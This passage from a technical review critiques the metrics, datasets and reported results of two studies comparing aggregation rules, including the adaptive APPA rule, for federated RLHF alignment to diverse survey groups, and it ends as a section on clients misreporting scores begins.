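Wasserstein distance can give misleading rewards when a question's options are not listed in order along a scale. One example prompt in the 2025 comparison by Srewa and colleagues asks about Germany's influence in the EU and lists the options as too much, too little, about the right amount, and don't know or refused. If everyone in a group answers "too much" and the distance follows the listed order, a model that always answers "too little" gets a reward of 0.67 and one that always answers "about the right amount" gets 0.33, so the opposite view counts as closer than the middle one. The 2025 paper still recommends Wasserstein or cosine for this dataset. In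 *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues switched to JS for the country data and kept Wasserstein for the US data, where most answers form a scale.

The 2025 paper also used KL divergence, which has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model writes 0.00 for an option that some of the group chose. This can easily happen when the model rounds to two decimal places. The paper reports both KL and Wasserstein as distances, so lower numbers are better and the worst-served group has the highest number.

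In the ranking version of the task, the model lists the options from most to least popular. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of options, counts the pairs that the model and the group put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. The Borda score in these papers gives credit only for options in exactly the right position. With four options, the positions are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points out of 10. (It isn't the Borda count described earlier.) If the group's order is A, B, C, D, the scores are as follows:

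| Model's order | Kendall's tau | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| D, A, B, C | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D, C, B, A | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The Borda score rewards getting the top of the list right, but it can give a complete reversal the same score as a list with one option badly out of place. Random orders average $1/K$ on the Borda score and zero on Kendall's tau. With four options, the Borda average is 0.25, so a score of 0.35 is not far above guessing.

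Rankings work whether or not the options have a natural order, because they depend only on how much support each option has. However, they ignore how large the differences in support are, and sampling error in the survey can easily reverse the order of two options with similar support.

### From answers to groups

A group's alignment score is its average reward over the test questions $Q$:

$$\mathrm{AS}_g=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j\in Q}r_{g,j},\qquad \mathrm{Avg\ AS}=\frac1N\sum_g \mathrm{AS}_g,\qquad \mathrm{Min\ AS}=\min_g \mathrm{AS}_g$$

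Min AS averages each group's scores over questions before taking the minimum, so it matches the per-group minimum objective. In both studies by Srewa and colleagues, however, the "Min" rule trains on the per-item minimum. These two minimums can rank models in opposite orders, as they did with policies A and B earlier. A low Min AS for the "Min" rule is therefore weak evidence against training to protect the worst-served group.

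The Fairness Index measures how evenly the groups fare on each question and then averages over questions:

$$\mathrm{FI}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j\in Q}\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CoV}_j^2},\qquad \mathrm{CoV}_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' rewards on question $j$, and CoV stands for coefficient of variation.

### An index from computer networking

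The term inside the sum is much older than RLHF. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed it at Digital Equipment Corporation as a way to judge how evenly a computer network shares its capacity. Their formula is the first expression below. The sum of the rewards is $N\mu$ and the sum of their squares is $N(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, which gives the rest:

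$$\frac{\big(\sum_g r_g\big)^2}{N\sum_g r_g^2}=\frac{N^2\mu^2}{N^2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}$$

Jain and colleagues explain the scale with an example of $20 shared among 100 people. If ten people get $2 each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10, so the scheme is "10% fair". This reading works well for money that someone either receives or doesn't, but badly for alignment scores, which are rarely near zero.

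The Jain index does not measure how high the rewards are. It equals 1 even if every group gives a reward of only 0.3. Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues, who study how users rate network services, stress in *Definition of QoE Fairness in Shared Systems* (2016) that a fairness figure does not measure how good a system is and needs to appear beside the average. The index can also fall when a change harms nobody. Raising one of two groups from 0.8 to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.8 lowers it from 1 to 0.997. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) makes the general point that the allocation with the highest Jain index may still allow someone to be made better off without making anyone else worse off.

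In *APPA*, this weakness extends to answers that the server can't parse, which get a reward of zero from every group. To avoid dividing by zero, Srewa and colleagues set FI to 1 whenever all groups give the same reward, so as described, an unreadable answer counts as perfectly fair.

The other weakness is that adding the same amount to every reward raises the index. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.80, while 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.92. Jain and colleagues prove that this always happens when the rewards are unequal, and they consider it desirable. That is reasonable for money, because a one-dollar difference matters less between people with $101 and $102 than between people with $1 and $2. The same argument doesn't apply to a score whose zero point is set by convention.

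Several conventions in the published experiments have this effect. The cosine similarity of two distributions can't be negative, but *APPA* rescales it as if it could, by adding 1 and halving. Similarities of 1.0 and 0.5 become rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, and the index rises from 0.90 to 0.98 with no change in the model. *APPA* also doesn't specify the logarithm base in its JS formula. With natural logarithms, the reward can't fall below about 0.31, which also raises the index.

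Whether the score measures distance or closeness matters even more. Two groups at Wasserstein distances of 0.04 and 0.08 give an index of 0.90. If the score is one minus the distance, the same groups score 0.96 and 0.92, and the index is 0.9995. The 2025 comparison also reports FI for Kendall's tau, which can be negative, although Jain and colleagues restrict their index to non-negative amounts. If one group scores 0.5 and another −0.5, the mean is zero and the index is undefined.

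An FI of 0.95 may not show much about fairness, because the index is always high when rewards fall in a narrow range. By a 1984 theorem, if the largest reward is at most $k$ times the smallest, the index can't fall below $4k/(k+1)^2$. When all groups score between 0.6 and 0.9, $k$ is 1.5 and the index is at least 0.96. The rescaled cosine reward always lies between 0.5 and 1, so its index is at least 0.89 whatever the model does.

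Training that helps every group equally also raises FI, even though the gaps between groups stay the same. For example, if the mean rises from 0.68 to 0.86 while the standard deviation between groups stays at 0.17, FI rises from 0.94 to 0.96.

Hoßfeld and colleagues propose a replacement that doesn't depend on the zero point:

$$F=1-\frac{2\sigma}{H-L}$$

$H$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest possible scores, and $F$ is 0 when half the users are at each extreme. In that case, the Jain index is 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 5 but falls to 0.50 if the scale is relabeled as 0 to 1, while $F$ stays at 0. $F$ needs a score with known limits, so it can't be used with KL divergence. It also reaches its maximum whenever all users have the same score, even a low one such as 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

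The table applies these measures to the running example, where the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The third row shows the average rule with 0.5 subtracted from every reward and the length of the scale kept at 1.

| Rewards | Mean | Lowest | Gap between best and worst | Jain index | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every group | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average rule | 0.904 | 0.812 | 0.160 | 0.994 | 0.865 |
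| Average rule, minus 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.312 | 0.160 | 0.973 | 0.865 |
| Minimum rule | 0.898 | 0.878 | 0.060 | 0.999 | 0.943 |

The Jain index differs by only 0.005 between the average and minimum rules. The difference is much clearer in the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Other ways to find who loses

The gap between the best and worst groups is easy to understand and doesn't change when a constant is added to every group's score. However, it depends on only two groups. Chance alone widens it when there are more groups or fewer test questions per group.

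The average score over the worst-served tenth of groups is steadier than the minimum score. Suppose 60 groups are all served equally well and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the lowest score will be about 0.023 below the true score, and the mean of the lowest six will be about 0.017 below it. With eight or ten groups, a tenth is at most one group, so this measure makes little sense.

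Neither measure shows whether a group scores badly because it has to share the model. A third option, similar to the alignment gap in MaxMin-RLHF, compares each group's score with the score of a model trained for that group alone. Suppose one group gets 0.80 from the shared model and would get 0.82 from its own, while another gets 0.85 and would get 0.98. Min AS is the first group's score, even though sharing lowers that score by only 0.02 and lowers the second group's by 0.13. Jain and colleagues handled customers who pay different amounts in a similar way, by dividing what each customer receives by what that customer is entitled to.

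This comparison is the best of the three for judging an aggregation rule because it isolates what the rule can affect. But it takes the most resources, and it can mislead when a group has little data. The group's own model will then be poor, so the group will appear to lose almost nothing from aggregation.

### Whose answers the datasets contain

Most of the evidence on aggregation rules comes from two collections of opinion polls. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which gives the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Srewa and colleagues use 2,554 of its multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as politics, religion, technology and the media, and treat each country as a group. The respondents answered pollsters' questions and never saw a model's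 output.

Each country answered only some of the questions, so many country-question pairs have no data. The figures are national shares, which hide divisions within a country. If 60% of a country says yes, the dataset doesn't show whether that is 60% everywhere or nearly everyone in the cities and hardly anyone outside them.

OpinionQA covers only the United States, but in more detail. Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak and colleagues built it from public opinion polls on topics from abortion to automation, with results for 60 demographic groups (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023). They found that the language models of the time were about as far from these groups' views as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The gap remained even when a model was told which group to represent. The models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially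 poorly.

Neither of those groups is among the eight that Srewa and colleagues plot in *APPA*. Several of the eight, such as Republicans and conservatives, probably give similar answers. OpinionQA's groups also overlap, and the results provide little evidence about combinations such as widowed men in the South.

Opinion polls can't show how groups judge a paragraph of advice or a summary. Two other datasets contain preferences over open-ended answers. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries to the ratings they gave while talking to 21 language models. It records who each rater is and what they asked about, but it has an average of only 20 people per country, too few to treat most countries as groups. Participants also chose their own topics, so two groups' ratings may differ because they asked about different things.

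Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), deals with that last problem by having at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts. About two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. When a model writes several answers to the same prompt in the usual way, they tend to resemble each other, and raters can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. The researchers therefore sampled the candidate answers so that they would differ.

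Ten people can show that a prompt divides opinion, but they are too few to measure accurately how much. A share estimated from ten people has a standard error of up to 0.16, and splitting them into groups makes the error larger.

### Scoring against a guess

Because so many survey answers are missing, both studies by Srewa and colleagues score the model against PluralLLM's predictions, both during training and on the test questions. A high alignment score therefore means that the model matches those predictions, and it matches the group's actual preferences only as far as the predictions do.

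Random errors in the predictions mostly make scores noisier and lower. A predictor that makes groups look more alike than they are is more dangerous, and a shared network trained by averaging could plausibly do this. In the running example, suppose the predictor moves each group's yes-share halfway towards the average of the three, from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.77, 0.72 and 0.42. Under the average rule, the lowest reward would appear to be 0.953 when it is really 0.812, so most of the conflict between the groups would be missing from the results.

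The same error affects training. The minimum rule would settle at a yes-share of 0.592 instead of 0.55, and the 0.2 group's true reward would be 0.847 instead of 0.878. The reported Min AS would still be 0.969, so a fairness-aware rule could score very well while doing less for a group than it should.

The remedy is to compute the final scores only where real survey answers exist, using questions that the predictor didn't see in training. Survey shares have errors too, but a sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points at most, which researchers know how to estimate. Researchers should also report the predictor's error for each group. If it is 0.15 for one country and 0.03 for another, a difference of 0.02 between their alignment scores means very little.

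### Why the last round can mislead

A federated model can look stable on average while one client's results swing widely. In *When More Parameters Hurt*, Naseer and Shoaib (2026) tracked the worst-served client throughout training. Ten clients trained a model to sort news articles into four topics. In the most uneven setting, the largest client had 34,742 articles and the smallest had 118.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, reached an average accuracy of 75% by round 5, when accuracy for the worst-served client was 2%. Between rounds 15 and 50, the worst client's accuracy fluctuated between 15% and 32%, with 20.5% at round 20 and 30.7% at round 50. A comparison that stopped one aggregation rule at round 20 and another at round 50 would therefore show a ten-point gap even if the two rules performed equally well.

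Naseer and Shoaib tested whether giving smaller clients more weight in the average would help the worst-served client. At round 20, that client's accuracy was 20.5% with ordinary FedAvg, 19.6% when the smallest client had about 1.8 times the weight of the largest, and 17.4% when it had about 17 times the weight. (These ratios come from the paper's formula; its text swaps the stronger and weaker settings.) They conclude that changing the weights isn't enough. They may be right, but the differences are much smaller than the swings from round to round, and every result comes from a single random seed.

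Their main finding, that a pretrained model can do worse than a simpler one for the worst-served client, also depends on the dataset. On news articles, that client got 54.5% with the simpler network and 30.7% with DistilBERT. On tweets, DistilBERT did better, with 18.6% against 0%.

Unlike news topics, preferences often have no right answer, so these swings may differ in size in RLHF. Instability could still occur, particularly with adaptive rules. In the earlier example where the weights depended only on the latest round, the swings in the model's yes-share would take the lowest group reward from 0.77 to 0.64 and then to 0.56. APPA keeps a running history to prevent this, but its published tables report only the final PPO iteration, so readers can't check whether it succeeded.

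Plotting every group's score throughout training would show whether the same group stays lowest. A curve of the minimum score alone can't show this, because the lowest group may change from round to round. As a summary number, the average over the last several evaluations is more reliable than the final evaluation alone.

### A checklist for comparing rules

A convincing comparison would meet the following conditions. The published experiments meet some of them.

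1. Every rule gets the same amount of tuning. Rules that put the reward on different scales can change the effective strength of the KL penalty, so one shared setting may suit one rule and handicap another. The researchers should try the same number of learning rates and penalty strengths for each, choose between them on questions kept apart from the test set, and report how far each final model has moved from the reference model.

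2. Each result comes from several random seeds and has an interval. With five seeds per rule and a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, the margin on the difference between two rules is about 0.015. Smaller differences could easily be chance. The interval for Min AS should also allow for the choice of test questions, for example by resampling the questions many times and finding the lowest group again each time.

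3. The baselines include the log-mean-exp rule at several fixed values of $\alpha$ and the per-group minimum. The closest fixed match to APPA is $\alpha=-10$ applied to group averages, so only that comparison can show what the adaptive history adds. The per-group minimum matters because it aims directly at Min AS.

4. Some groups take no part in training. Srewa and colleagues held back a fifth of the questions, but they computed the scores for the groups that had trained the model. Leaving out a few countries, including at least one with unusual opinions, would show whether a rule helps people whom nobody consulted.

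5. The groups really disagree. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may be relatively favourable to agreement between groups. When groups nearly agree, a compromise costs them very little, so no rule can stand out. Results for the most contested quarter of the questions should appear separately.

6. At least one measure plays no part in training. A model trained on JS will usually improve on Wasserstein and cosine as well, because all three measure closeness to the same targets. A more independent test would ask the model each survey question directly 100 times and count its answers. FI isn't independent either, since the adaptive rule uses it to decide when to switch to averaging.

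7. The researchers name their main measure before they see the results. The 2025 comparison reports three kinds of summary for up to six scores under nine training set-ups, and with that many figures, almost any rule will come first somewhere.

8. People from each group judge the answers without knowing which rule produced them. This is essential for open-ended text, where no survey supplies the target. If 100 members of a group each compare one pair of answers, the margin on the winning share is about ten percentage points, so a study of this kind can detect only large differences.

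Meeting the first three conditions takes a lot of computing. Comparing seven rules, with four tuning runs and five final runs each, would take 63 runs for one model on one dataset. The *APPA* tables contain 36 trained combinations of rule, model, dataset and task, with one figure for each score. Doing 63 runs on one small model would be more informative for choosing an aggregation rule than doing single runs on several models.

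## What the direct comparisons found

Only two studies appear to have trained a language model by federated RLHF under several aggregation rules and compared how the groups fared. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki at the University of California, Irvine, conducted both, and each time concluded that the adaptive rule is best. The first study offers little support for this conclusion because its adaptive rule often worked as plain averaging. In the second, the adaptive rule, APPA, beats the others in most cases, typically by about 0.03 for the worst-served group, but the differences between the rules don't easily account for the pattern of results.

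Srewa and colleagues released the first study in December 2025 as a NeurIPS workshop paper. They trained Gemma-2-2B on the Pew country data under four rules: minimum, maximum, average and adaptive. In one task the model gave the share of people choosing each option, and in the other it ranked the options. They used six training rewards for the first task and three for the second, which made 36 PPO runs across the four rules.

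The second study, *APPA*, appeared in April 2026. It adds two models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and the US demographic groups from OpinionQA. It drops the maximum rule.

### The 2025 study: an adaptive rule that mostly averaged

For the task of writing down shares, Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule with a Wasserstein or cosine reward. They say that it serves the worst-off country better than averaging does. But the fine-tuned model's FI was already 0.98 on Wasserstein and 0.97 on cosine, above the 2025 threshold of 0.9, so the rule should have worked as averaging almost throughout. The results fit this:

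| Training reward | Measure | Adaptive | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | FI on KL | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cosine | Kendall's tau, mean of countries | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Cosine | Kendall's tau, worst country | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein | FI on KL | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Wasserstein | Wasserstein distance, worst country | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
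| Wasserstein | Kendall's tau, worst country | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The adaptive and average columns are identical in every row, while the columns for the other two rules differ from them. Results from separate training runs rarely match exactly by chance. The most likely explanation is that the two runs shared a random seed and were in effect the same run.

The adaptive formula could have more effect with the other rewards, where the fine-tuned model's FI was below 0.9 (0.88 on KL, 0.85 on Kendall's tau and 0.83 on Borda). It didn't help the worst-served country there either. After training on KL, that country's Kendall's tau was 0.18 under the adaptive rule and 0.29 under averaging. The figures were 0.34 and 0.38 after training on Kendall's tau, and both were 0.35 after training on Borda.

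The choice of reward mattered much more than the choice of aggregation rule. Mean cosine similarity was about 0.92 after training on cosine similarity, but only about 0.73 after training on Kendall's tau or Borda, which is below the fine-tuned model's 0.82.

### When a distance is called a reward

In the 2025 paper, the mean Wasserstein distance fell from 0.10 to between 0.03 and 0.05 when Wasserstein was the reward. The code must have reversed the sign somewhere, because PPO maximises its reward, and the paper's Wasserstein and KL formulas as written would have trained the model to move away from every country's preferences.

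The paper doesn't specify where the sign is reversed, and the effect of the minimum rule depends on this. Suppose one country is at a distance of 0.02 and another at 0.10. If each country reverses the sign first, the rewards are −0.02 and −0.10, and the minimum rule picks the badly served country. If the server takes the minimum first, it gets 0.02 and trains on the country that is already well served. In that case, the maximum rule would protect the worst-off country.

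The adaptive weights have the same ambiguity. They give the most weight to the groups with the lowest past scores, but if those scores are distances, the lowest belong to the best-served groups. This may not have mattered with Wasserstein, where the rule was equivalent to averaging, but it could have mattered with KL.

Even the column of minimum scores seems to change meaning. For the trained models, the "minimum" Wasserstein distance is higher than the mean, as expected if it describes the worst-served country. For the fine-tuned model, it is 0.08 against a mean of 0.10, so it must describe a country served better than average. The comparisons between rules for these two rewards are therefore hard to interpret. Cosine similarity and the ranking scores avoid this problem because higher is always better.

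### Rankings in the 2025 study

On the ranking task, the fine-tuned model had an FI of 0.87 on Borda, so the adaptive formula was probably active at least at the start of training. Each cell below gives the mean Borda score over countries, followed by the worst country's score. The fine-tuned model scored 0.50 and 0.41. The Binary reward is 1 if the whole ranking is right and 0 otherwise.

| Training reward | Adaptive | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
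|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Borda | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Binary | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.44 |

The adaptive rule did best with Borda training, where it had the highest mean and an FI of 0.95, against 0.92 for averaging. According to the table in Srewa and colleagues' paper, the worst-served country scored 0.45, slightly less than the 0.47 under averaging. They write that it scored about 0.61, the highest of any rule, but in the table 0.61 is the mean. They make the same mistake for binary training, writing that the worst-served country scored 0.53 when the table lists 0.42.

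With all three rewards, the worst-served country did at least as well under the maximum rule as under the adaptive rule. The maximum rule therefore didn't cause the collapse in the worst group's score that the paper also warns is possible. If training on the best-served country's score doesn't harm the worst-served one, the countries probably agree on most rankings, which would support the researchers' own doubts about the Pew data.

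### The 2026 study: distributions

The second study is better designed. Every reward now measures closeness, the threshold for switching to averaging is 0.99, and the groups used to test APPA differ more. The table gives Avg AS followed by Min AS on held-out questions, measured by JS for countries and Wasserstein for US groups, which were also the training rewards.

| Groups and model | Fine-tuned only | Minimum | Average | APPA |
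|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

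APPA has the highest mean and the highest minimum in every row. For Gemma on countries, the worst-served country rises from 0.812 under averaging to 0.843 under APPA, a typical gain of about 4%. On the US groups the gain is about 2%.

In the US rows, fine-tuning on majority labels left Gemma's worst-served group 0.121 below the average. PPO on the groups' rewards cut this gap to 0.037 under averaging and to 0.030 under both the minimum rule and APPA. This may be the study's most useful result, because a developer who replaced majority labels with separate group rewards would get most of the benefit from any of the three rules.

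The exception is Qwen on the US groups, where the minimum rule reached an Avg AS of 0.823 against APPA's 0.780 and also had the highest FI. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, which they think made it less responsive to the Wasserstein reward and left too little contrast for the adaptive weights to use. Size alone can't be the reason, since the same model learned well under the minimum rule. Their explanation would make more sense if APPA's smaller rewards had left its signal weak relative to the KL penalty.

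### Rankings and the 28% headline

*APPA* reports in its abstract that the rule improves the worst-served group's alignment by up to 28% over averaging. The figure comes from Gemma's rankings for countries, in the first row below. The cells again give Avg AS and Min AS, but on the Borda score.

| Groups and model | Fine-tuned only | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
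| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

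Gemma's worst-served country scored 0.461 under APPA and 0.359 under averaging, a gain of 28%. Before any training, the worst-served country scored 0.434, so averaging ended well below the starting point and APPA about 6% above it. Much of the 28% gain therefore reflects how badly averaging did in this one case.

The two tables contain eleven comparisons between APPA and averaging, and APPA has the higher Min AS in all of them. The gains range from 0.006 to 0.103, with a median of 0.031. This consistency is more persuasive than any single figure, but the comparisons share models, data and code, so a flaw in one averaging run could easily affect the others.

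APPA's case is much weaker on the US rankings. The minimum rule served the worst group better than APPA did for both Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230). Srewa and colleagues report this but argue that APPA still strikes the better balance, since it has a higher mean and a higher FI for both models. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

For Gemma and Qwen, the fine-tuned model had a higher Min AS than any of the PPO runs, which the paper doesn't mention. All the US minimums are also low in absolute terms, and with Qwen they fall below the 0.25 expected from ordering four options at random, under every aggregation rule.

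### Who was worst served?

Srewa and colleagues never name the worst-served group. They plot individual scores for eight countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, India and the United States, and for eight US groups. With Gemma and APPA, all eight countries score between 0.88 and 0.89, which the paper presents as evidence that the gains are widely spread. But the mean score over all countries is 0.861 and the lowest is 0.843, so every plotted country did better than average and the worst-served one isn't in the plot.

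The US plot has the same problem. The lowest group it shows under APPA is men, at 0.88, which is above both the mean over all groups (0.872) and the minimum (0.842). The statement that no country lost ground under APPA is based only on the plotted countries. Min AS does rise, which is reassuring, but a reader can't tell who is in the lowest group or whether the same group stayed lowest throughout.

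### Why did APPA beat averaging at its own aim?

APPA raised both the minimum and the mean, though a fairness-aware rule might be expected to raise the minimum at some expense to the mean. Srewa and colleagues present this as its main strength. They argue that averaging lets dominant groups control the training signal, while the minimum rule discards the signal from all but the lowest-scoring group.

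APPA's higher mean is puzzling. Avg AS is the mean of the groups' rewards, which is what the average rule trains the model to maximise, apart from the KL penalty and the score for correct formatting. No other rule should beat a fully trained averaging model by much on the training questions, though small differences could appear on test questions. With Gemma and Llama, APPA leads by 0.022 on countries and about 0.013 on US groups, which suggests that the averaging runs did not reach the highest mean that averaging can achieve. Dominance by large groups can't explain APPA's lead, since every group had equal weight.

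Training seems to have failed in Qwen's averaging run on countries. The score fell slightly, from 0.730 to 0.726, while the other two rules took the same model above 0.80. A harmful compromise between countries is a less plausible explanation, because their scores were close together throughout and a change that helped the worst-served country would normally have raised the mean too. This run also produced the largest gain for APPA among the distribution results, from 0.706 to 0.809.

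The results for the minimum rule point the same way. With Gemma and Llama on countries, the minimum and average rules, the two extremes, finish within 0.005 of each other on both Avg AS and Min AS. APPA's weights should lead to a compromise somewhere between them, close to what a fixed $\alpha$ of −10 would give. But its scores are above both. If moving all the way from one extreme to the other changes almost nothing, a point in between shouldn't gain 0.02 to 0.03. (The match isn't exact, because the minimum rule works answer by answer and APPA's weights come from group averages.)

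That leaves differences in training, including the scale of APPA's rewards. Formatting may also contribute. Llama's format score on countries was 0.977 under APPA and 0.962 under averaging. If completely unreadable answers caused that difference, and they score zero in testing as they do in training, it would account for about 0.013 of APPA's 0.022 lead. Gemma's format scores were closer, at 0.963 and 0.957.

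The remaining possible explanation is chance, since neither study reports repeated runs with different seeds or any uncertainty intervals. *APPA* also claims better trade-offs than rules with a fixed $\alpha$, but it tests only the two extremes, the average and the minimum, and not $\alpha=-10$, which was a close match.

### An unexplained gap of 0.03 in the Fairness Index

Srewa and colleagues also present FI as evidence that APPA is fairer than averaging. On the measures used for training, it came out as follows:

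| Groups and model | Fine-tuned only | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.9399 | 0.9695 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9391 | 0.9694 | 0.9994 | 0.9995 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.9394 | 0.9693 | 0.9993 | 0.9996 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.9337 | 0.9644 | 0.9946 | 0.9942 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9247 | 0.9645 | 0.9937 | 0.9940 |

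Averaging has an FI about 0.03 below that of the minimum rule in every row. The paper reports FI on three measures for each of three models, and the gap is exactly 0.0300 in six of the nine comparisons on countries. Models of different sizes would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap through their behaviour.

The small gap in FI also reflects a large difference in variation between countries. For Gemma on countries, an FI of 0.9695 corresponds to a standard deviation between countries of about 0.15 on a single question, while an FI of 0.9995 corresponds to about 0.02. Yet the two runs have almost the same mean and minimum scores.

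It is hard to see how any rule could achieve that. The model gives all countries the same answer, so their rewards differ only because their targets do. On a yes/no question, every country gets the same reward only if their yes-shares are all equal, or if they take two values equally far from the model's answer. If the shares are all equal, any answer would give equal rewards, so averaging would also have an FI near 1. The other case would require countries to split this way on nearly every question, which isn't plausible.

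The Qwen results are another reason for doubt. Qwen's averaging run ended within 0.006 of the fine-tuned model's mean on all three measures, so its answers were probably about as good as before. But its FI rose by 0.030 on each measure.

In the 2025 study, averaging had an FI of 0.99 on both the Wasserstein and cosine measures. The later paper used new scales for these measures that should raise the index, but averaging had an FI of only 0.97 on both.

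APPA's own figures are odd for a similar reason. APPA uses the average rule when FI is above 0.99, and the averaging runs suggest that this rule leads to an FI of about 0.97. One would therefore expect APPA's FI to hover around 0.99. The US figures of 0.994 are close to that, but on countries APPA finishes above 0.999. Srewa and colleagues attribute the high values to successful alignment, after which averaging takes over. That could be right if training ended soon after the switch, but the paper doesn't show FI over time.

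A difference in how the runs were scored would explain the regularity better. For instance, if one evaluation gave 3% of the questions an index of zero and another gave them 1, the gap would be exactly this size on every measure. This is a guess, and seeing the index for each question would settle it. Until then, Avg AS and Min AS are better evidence than FI. Their results for countries are also less favorable. With Gemma, the gap between the mean and the worst-served country widened under every rule, even though FI rose. It was 0.007 after fine-tuning, 0.018 under APPA and 0.027 under averaging.

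### The two studies disagree about averaging

Gemma's country rankings with Borda training appear in both studies, which allows a rough check of one against the other.

| Study and rule | Avg AS | Min AS |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, fine-tuned only | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2025, average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 2025, adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2026, fine-tuned only | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| 2026, average | 0.469 | 0.359 |
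| 2026, APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 |

The worst-served country did about 0.11 better under averaging in the 2025 run than in the 2026 run. This difference is slightly larger than the gain reported as 28%, and it puts the 2025 averaging result level with APPA.

The distribution task shows the same pattern. In 2025, training on cosine similarity with the average rule gave a mean Wasserstein distance of 0.05, or a closeness of 0.95. In 2026, training on Jensen-Shannon (JS) gave a closeness of 0.890 with the average rule and 0.912 with APPA.

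The second study used a fine-tuning learning rate one-tenth of the first study's, PPO adapters of half the rank, and a prompt that allowed any number of options instead of exactly four. Any of these differences could shift the scores, and the weaker starting point probably matters most. Ordinary training choices therefore moved the results more than the choice of aggregation rule did. The second paper doesn't cite the first, so it doesn't explain the change.

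### Stated limits and outside evidence

Srewa and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that their results cover one model and one dataset, that multiple-choice questions are a controlled setting, and that groups with more sharply conflicting preferences would provide a harder test. Their 2026 paper partly addresses these limits by adding more models and US groups. In it, they leave long-form writing and code to later work and call the design of group rewards for such tasks an open problem. Both papers include their prompts and most of their training settings, and each run in the second needs only one A100 graphics card, so a university group could repeat the key comparisons with several seeds.

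Nobody outside the Irvine team appears to have compared averaging, fairness-aware and adaptive rules directly by October 2026. Other work on federated RLHF, such as that of Wu and colleagues and Koo and colleagues, proposes different designs instead.

The image-question experiment by Lu and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside test. They used the 2025 paper's method as a baseline but did not report results for a minimum rule or for the worst-served group.

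## Misreporting, manipulation and privacy

The server in Srewa and colleagues' federated loop accepts whatever scores the groups return, so a group could send false scores to pull the model towards its own view. The gain would depend on the aggregation rule, and the rules that protect badly served groups are the easiest to exploit.

### What each rule rewards

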